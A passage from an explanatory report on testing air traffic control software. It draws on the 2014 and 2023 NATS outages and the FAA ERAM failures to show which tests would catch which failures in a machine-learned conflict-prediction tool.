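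The useful safety evidence would therefore concern overload. The FAA could compare how often sectors exceeded their planned number of aircraft before and after SMART, how often a recommended route closed once aircraft were on it, and how many extra instructions controllers then had to give. Fifty days from late September also miss most of the summer thunderstorm season and nearly all of the winter, when a tool for avoiding weather matters most.

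Before SMART influenced traffic, its forecasts could be compared with what happened. This is harder now that managers act on them. If SMART correctly predicts that a sector will be overloaded and managers prevent it by rerouting ten flights, the forecast looks like a false alarm. Records of such cases are as misleading for retraining as records of conflicts that controllers resolved. The FAA can avoid this by storing each forecast with the actions that followed it, and by testing new versions on archived days from before 21 September, when no one was yet acting on SMART's advice.

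## Failures that testing missed

Air traffic software that does not use machine learning goes through many of the same tests as a learned tool, and some of it has still failed in service. One British system failed in 2014 and another in 2023, and the American en-route system failed in 2014 and again in 2015. The failures mainly reduced capacity. Airlines delayed or cancelled large numbers of flights, but investigators of both British failures found no sign that aircraft had come too close to each other.

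### A wrong limit at Swanwick

On the afternoon of 12 December 2014, controllers at Swanwick, who handle high-level traffic over England and Wales, lost the server that supplies flight data to their screens. Walmsley, Anderson and colleagues (2015), in *NATS System Failure 12 December 2014*, traced the failure to a check in the code that used the civil limit of 151 controller and supervisor roles instead of the combined civil and military limit of 193.

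The wrong limit applied only when someone put a workstation into Watching Mode, a training display that copies another workstation's data. On 11 December, NATS added military roles, and the next day the total reached 153 for the first time. A controller then entered Watching Mode by mistake. The check failed, and the server shut itself down so that nobody would see wrong data.

The standby server took over and received the same command, because the workstations resend any command the main server hasn't finished. Resending works well when a machine has broken down, but this fault was in code that both servers ran, so the standby shut down too. Engineers restored one server in about an hour. NATS estimated that the failure affected up to 1,900 flights and 230,000 passengers that day.

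The fault dated from the 1990s and had been in the live system since 2002. When NATS examined the logs after the failure, it found that controllers entered Watching Mode by accident roughly every other day. If that rate held for 12 years, they had done so about 2,000 times without a failure. This did not show what would happen with more than 151 roles, because there had never been that many.

The tests also left a gap at higher numbers of roles. The supplier's acceptance tests in 1999 included some use of Watching Mode, with more than 130 but fewer than 151 roles. NATS preferred to test with 146 roles in its laboratory because this resembled normal operation. The laboratory had enough workstations to reach 193, but not with realistic traffic.

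Testing a limit doesn't require trying every combination of workstation modes, which Walmsley and colleagues point out would take about 100 years at one a second. Each workstation has five modes, so it takes five tests to put one workstation into each mode with all 193 roles in use. One of these tests would have shut down both servers in the laboratory. The traffic doesn't need to be realistic, because the fault depends only on the number of roles.

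The enquiry thought that reading the code offered the best chance of finding the fault, because the module's specification covered any role but the code could store only civil ones. Reviewers formally inspected the module and found other faults, but missed this one. In 1996, developers fixed a similar fault in the same package after that fault had brought down both servers. There is no evidence that anyone then checked the rest of the package. At the time, the developers were dealing with many failures every day.

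After the server restarted, another slip could still have caused the same failure because 153 roles were in use. Managers were told that evening that the number was 142. They learned the correct number at 20:45, five hours after the restart, and ordered the removal of seven roles.

### The American en-route system

The FAA's En Route Automation Modernization system (ERAM) handles more than 3 million high-altitude flights a month. The US Department of Transportation's Office of Inspector General (2018) counted seven failures since 2014, two of them serious. A single unusual flight plan caused a failure in April 2014. In August 2015, after an upgrade, a software tool at the controllers' workstations overloaded the system's memory, disrupting thousands of flights over several days.

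The FAA planned to have ERAM at all 20 en-route centres by the end of 2010, but software problems at the two key test sites, Salt Lake City and Seattle, delayed it, according to the DOT Office of Inspector General (2012). The agency declared the system fully operational in March 2015, according to Occupational Health & Safety's *DOT Inspector General Auditing FAA's Work on ERAM Outages* (2016). The August failure at the Washington centre came five months later. At 3 million flights a month, ERAM would have handled about 15 million in that time, but only those after the upgrade could provide evidence about what the upgrade had changed.

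Even a long run of replayed traffic might not have exposed this memory fault, because a replay sends flights through the system without anyone opening, adjusting or closing a tool at a workstation. A practical test would be a script that opens, adjusts and closes tools thousands of times overnight on every simulated workstation. For the April failure, engineers could have fed the system extreme flight plans and checked that it rejected each one and kept working.

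The backup arrangements also had gaps. Federal guidelines require contingency plans to be tested every year, but the FAA had not done this for ERAM. It also planned to remove a separate backup system, which was incompatible with ERAM's upgrades, before it had established whether ERAM's two redundant channels would be enough on their own. They might not be, because two channels that run the same software and hold the same data can run out of memory together.

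By 2020 the inspector general considered ERAM more reliable and its outages rare (AINonline, 2020). That record is only partly useful for judging the current system because, in the inspector general's view, upgrades due for completion in 2025 would leave the FAA with essentially a new system (Aviation Daily, *FAA’s ERAM ‘Will Be A New System,’ IG Says*).

### Two places called DVL

At 08:32 on 28 August 2023, a public holiday in England, NATS's flight-plan processor received a plan for a flight from Los Angeles to Paris. The processor finds the part of each route that lies in British airspace and passes it on to the controllers' system. CAA's *Independent Review of NATS (En Route) Plc’s Flight Planning System Failure* (2024) explains what went wrong:

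1. EUROCONTROL's central system had added waypoints to the airline's plan, as it normally does.
2. The processor found where the flight would enter British airspace and looked for the exit. It accepted only waypoints that were also in the airline's original plan.
3. It correctly rejected two candidates that EUROCONTROL had added, and then reached Deauville in France, whose code is DVL.
4. The original plan did contain a DVL, but it was Devil's Lake in North Dakota. The processor accepted it as the exit.
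5. The flight now appeared to leave British airspace long before entering it. The processor treated this as a critical error and disconnected itself.

The backup took over, processed the same plan and disconnected itself too. The whole sequence took about 20 seconds. Staff could enter only about 60 plans an hour by hand, compared with 700 to 800 in a typical busy hour, so NATS had to restrict traffic. The failure affected more than 700,000 people and probably cost between £75 million and £100 million.

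The processor had handled over 15 million plans since September 2018 without this happening. With no failures in 15 million plans, the 95% upper limit on the failure rate is

$$\frac{3}{15{,}000{,}000} = 2 \times 10^{-7} \text{ per plan,}$$

or one in 5 million. At the average of about 8,300 plans a day, that still allows a shutdown every 20 months. Nearly five years of clean service was therefore weaker evidence than it sounds.

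The evidence was weaker still because the software had changed. In June 2024, NATS discovered that the 2018 version contained a separate check that would have detected the nonsensical result, sent the plan to a person and moved on to the next one. NATS hadn't known that the check existed. The supplier, Frequentis Comsoft, largely rewrote the software in 2021 to support a new route structure in the upper airspace controlled from Prestwick, and the new version lacked the check. Only plans processed after the rewrite are evidence about the version that failed. Depending on when in 2021 that version entered service, they are consistent with shutdowns as often as every 7 to 11 months.

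The original tests used large volumes of historic and simulated flight plans and judged the processor by its overall output. NATS's investigation concluded that the failure needed a combination of at least six attributes, which would have been extremely difficult to predict, and that nobody could test every scenario. The CAA panel was more critical, and its case is stronger because NATS had described how to handle duplicate waypoints in a design guide, and the supplier missed that step when writing the code. Testers could have checked that step without predicting the combination that caused the failure. NATS also reports that the guide's individual steps never became formal requirements, which probably explains why no test covered this one.

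A practical test would have started with recorded plans. A program could have taken 10,000 of them and, in each one, renamed a waypoint before British airspace to match one just beyond the exit. Even at the ordinary busy rate of 800 plans an hour, the processor would have handled them all in about half a day. Some of those plans would probably have had the other attributes too, since six yes-or-no attributes have only 64 combinations.

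In a simpler test, engineers could have made the processor fail on one flight plan, by any means, and watched how the backup handled the same plan. They wouldn't have needed to know anything about waypoints.

### Backups that repeat the failure

The 2023 failure came less than nine years after the one at Swanwick, and the backup failed in the same way. In both cases the designers had added a second machine mainly to protect against hardware faults. Suppose that a server's hardware fails on a given day with probability $h$, and that an input capable of crashing the software arrives with probability $s$. With two identical servers, the chance of losing both is roughly

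$$h^2 + s.$$

If the hardware risk $h$ is 1 in 1,000 and the software risk $s$ is 1 in 2,000, adding a second server reduces the hardware risk to one in a million but leaves the software risk unchanged. The total risk falls by only two-thirds, and a third or fourth server would make almost no difference. Cutting the power to the main server tests only the hardware part, $h^2$. To test the software part, engineers have to crash the main server with a bad input while the backup is connected.

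Running different software on the backup would help but is expensive. NATS does this for its most safety-critical systems, such as radio and radar, but neither NATS nor Frequentis Comsoft knew of any provider that did it for flight plans. The panel thought the processor should at least have been able to set aside a plan that stopped it from working. The supplier objected that later messages update earlier ones, so losing one can corrupt the rest. NATS argued that the software couldn't determine whether one plan or many were at fault, and that the error had prevented it from passing the plan to a person.

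NATS's later discovery undermines much of that defence, because the 2018 version would have handed this flight plan to a person and kept running. A processor could also set aside one bad plan, alert the staff, and stop only if the next few fail too.

Running two copies of the same learned model doesn't protect against a wrong prediction, because both copies make it. The invented centre's fallback is the old version of its conflict tool, which is in a sense different software but learned from many of the same recordings. In the regression set of 10,000 encounters, the old version missed 40 and the new one missed 30. If these misses were independent, the expected number of encounters missed by both would be about 0.12, but both versions missed 22. Switching back to the old version therefore protects against a crash and against the eight misses unique to the new version, but not against the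 22 they share.

### Interfaces and upgrades

The 2023 outage lasted for hours partly because a separate message switch, which delivers the plans, kept resending the bad one to the processor. The switch keeps each plan at the front of a queue until the processor confirms that it has finished, and the processor never confirmed the bad plan. Each time engineers restarted the processor, it received the same plan and disconnected itself again. They had paused the flow of new messages, but the bad plan was in a different queue.

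NATS called in the supplier after four hours, and the supplier estimates it found the solution within 30 minutes. NATS's engineers knew each of the two systems well but knew less about how they worked together. NATS wrote in its investigation that constant upgrades made an up-to-date map of all its systems "effectively impossible". It classed this as a minor finding, but the panel thought it was major.

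A learned tool depends on its connections to other systems at least as much. The centre should test the whole chain, from the transmitted descent rate to the controller's screen, with messages that are late, repeated or impossible to process. It should also rehearse the recovery with the engineers who will be on duty, partly to learn how long it takes to get the right person. In 2023 the engineer who could perform a full restart was at home and reached the site more than three hours after the failure.

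The three failures with the clearest history all followed a change. Swanwick failed the day after NATS added the military roles, the American failure of 2015 followed an upgrade, and the British processor lost its protective check in a rewrite. At Swanwick, the number of roles grew while the faulty code stayed the same. Opening a new sector or accepting a new aircraft type can expose an old fault in the same way, so such changes need tests even when the model has not changed.

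Replaying ordinary flight plans through the 2018 and 2021 versions would probably not have revealed the lost check, because the check mattered only for plans that produced nonsense. Running both versions on deliberately damaged plans, with waypoints swapped or repeated, could have shown that one version passed them to a person and the other shut down. Engineers can test a retrained model the same way, by giving the old and new versions impossible speeds, frozen altitudes and missing values, and looking for inputs that only the old version handles safely.

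An outside review might have helped, but regulators choose what to review mainly by its effect on safety. The CAA audited 22 of the 88 changes that NATS notified in 2021. It did not audit the rewrite, because the change seemed unlikely to introduce significant safety risks. The events of 2023 support that judgement about safety, but they also show that a change can be very costly even when it poses little danger to aircraft.

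### What is different about a learned tool

Engineers found the Swanwick fault within hours, in an application of more than 2 million lines of code. They used the logs to trace it to one module, read the code, and saw that it didn't match its specification. The repair changed one check. A learned model has no line of code that contains the figure of 1,200 feet a minute for a Type T, so engineers have to infer the cause of an error from the training data and experiments.

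However, the model is only part of a learned tool. Ordinary code receives the messages, converts the units, stores the tracks and draws the warnings, and it can have the same kinds of fault that caused these outages. Engineers can inspect that code and test its limits in the usual way. Some of the test budget should go to this code, even though the model is the unfamiliar part.

**Gradual decline.** A learned tool can get worse gradually as the traffic changes, whereas the conventional systems worked normally until they failed. Suppose the conflict tool misses 1 conflict in 3,200 for the aircraft types it knows, but 1 in 100 for a new type. When the new type is involved in 1% of conflicts, the overall rate is about 1 in 2,400. At 10%, it is 1 in 780, more than four times the target, even though the software hasn't changed. No test before release can measure the miss rate for an aircraft type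 that isn't flying yet, so the centre would have to rely on its monitoring of each type in service.

**Wrong output without an error message.** The British systems detected an error and stopped. This caused enormous disruption, but NATS's engineers got an alert immediately, and controllers never received the bad data. The conflict tool in the Type T event raised no alarm because a descent rate of 1,200 feet a minute is plausible.

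A separate check can make some of these silent errors visible. In the Type T event, the aircraft falls another 800 feet below its predicted path every minute. A check set to trigger at a difference of 400 feet would do so after 30 seconds, three minutes before the loss of separation. The tool's own warning came 90 seconds before the loss.

Such a check would also react to many harmless errors. Project Bluebird's digital twin had an average error of 566 feet a minute for descending Boeing 737-800s, and an error of that size would grow to 400 feet in 42 seconds. The check should therefore apply only where another aircraft is close enough for the error to matter. It should also withdraw the prediction only for the aircraft with the error and mark that aircraft on the screen. If it shut down the whole tool, one unusual descent could remove every controller's conflict warnings, much as one unusual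 flight plan stopped the British processor.

### Why an absence of published failures would prove little

Inquiries like the British ones follow failures that stop traffic. Bad predictions from a learned tool don't stop traffic, and the only entry in the safety log may be that a controller turned an aircraft. If a centre finds no published failures of tools like its own, it can conclude only that none has caused a well-publicised disaster attributed to the model, not that the tools rarely fail.

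Suppose ten similar tools have each been in service for five years, with no published failure. If every failure became public, the 95% upper limit on the failure rate would be 3 failures in 50 tool-years, or one per tool every 17 years. If only 1 failure in 20 became public, the limit would be 1.2 a year for each tool. The limit depends mostly on the share of failures that people notice and report, which a centre can't estimate from the absence of reports. A centre will learn more by asking other users of the same tool for their monitoring data.

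### Which tests find which failures

The entries below are judgements based on these outages and the Type T example. "Failure search" refers to methods such as adaptive stress testing.

| Failure | Likely found by | Found only if someone thought of it, by | Not found by |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A rare combination of valid inputs, as in 2023 | No standard test | Altered recordings, failure search, code inspection | Replay of ordinary traffic, long runs |
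| A limit exceeded as the system grows, as at Swanwick | Tests at the full stated capacity in every mode | Code inspection | Any test at normal size |
| Memory that fills up with traffic | Long continuous run, shadow running | Code inspection | Short replays, controller trials |
| Memory that fills up as controllers use a tool | No standard test | Long run with scripted use of every tool | Replay, shadow running |
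| Main and backup systems that fail on the same input | Crashing the main system with a bad input | Design review | Cutting the power to the main system |
| Live data that arrive late or twice | Shadow running | Failure search, tests of the whole chain | Replay from a tidy archive |
| A safety check lost in an upgrade | Both versions run on damaged inputs | Code inspection | Replay of ordinary traffic |
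| A learned model that is wrong about a common kind of flight | Replay with results split by aircraft type, shadow running | Failure search | Code inspection |
| A learned model that is wrong about a very rare kind of flight | No standard test | Failure search | Replay, short shadow running |
| Gradual decline as traffic changes | Monitoring in service | Simulation of expected future traffic | Tests on past traffic |
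| A controller who trusts a wrong output | No standard test | Controller trial with staged errors | Any test of the software alone |
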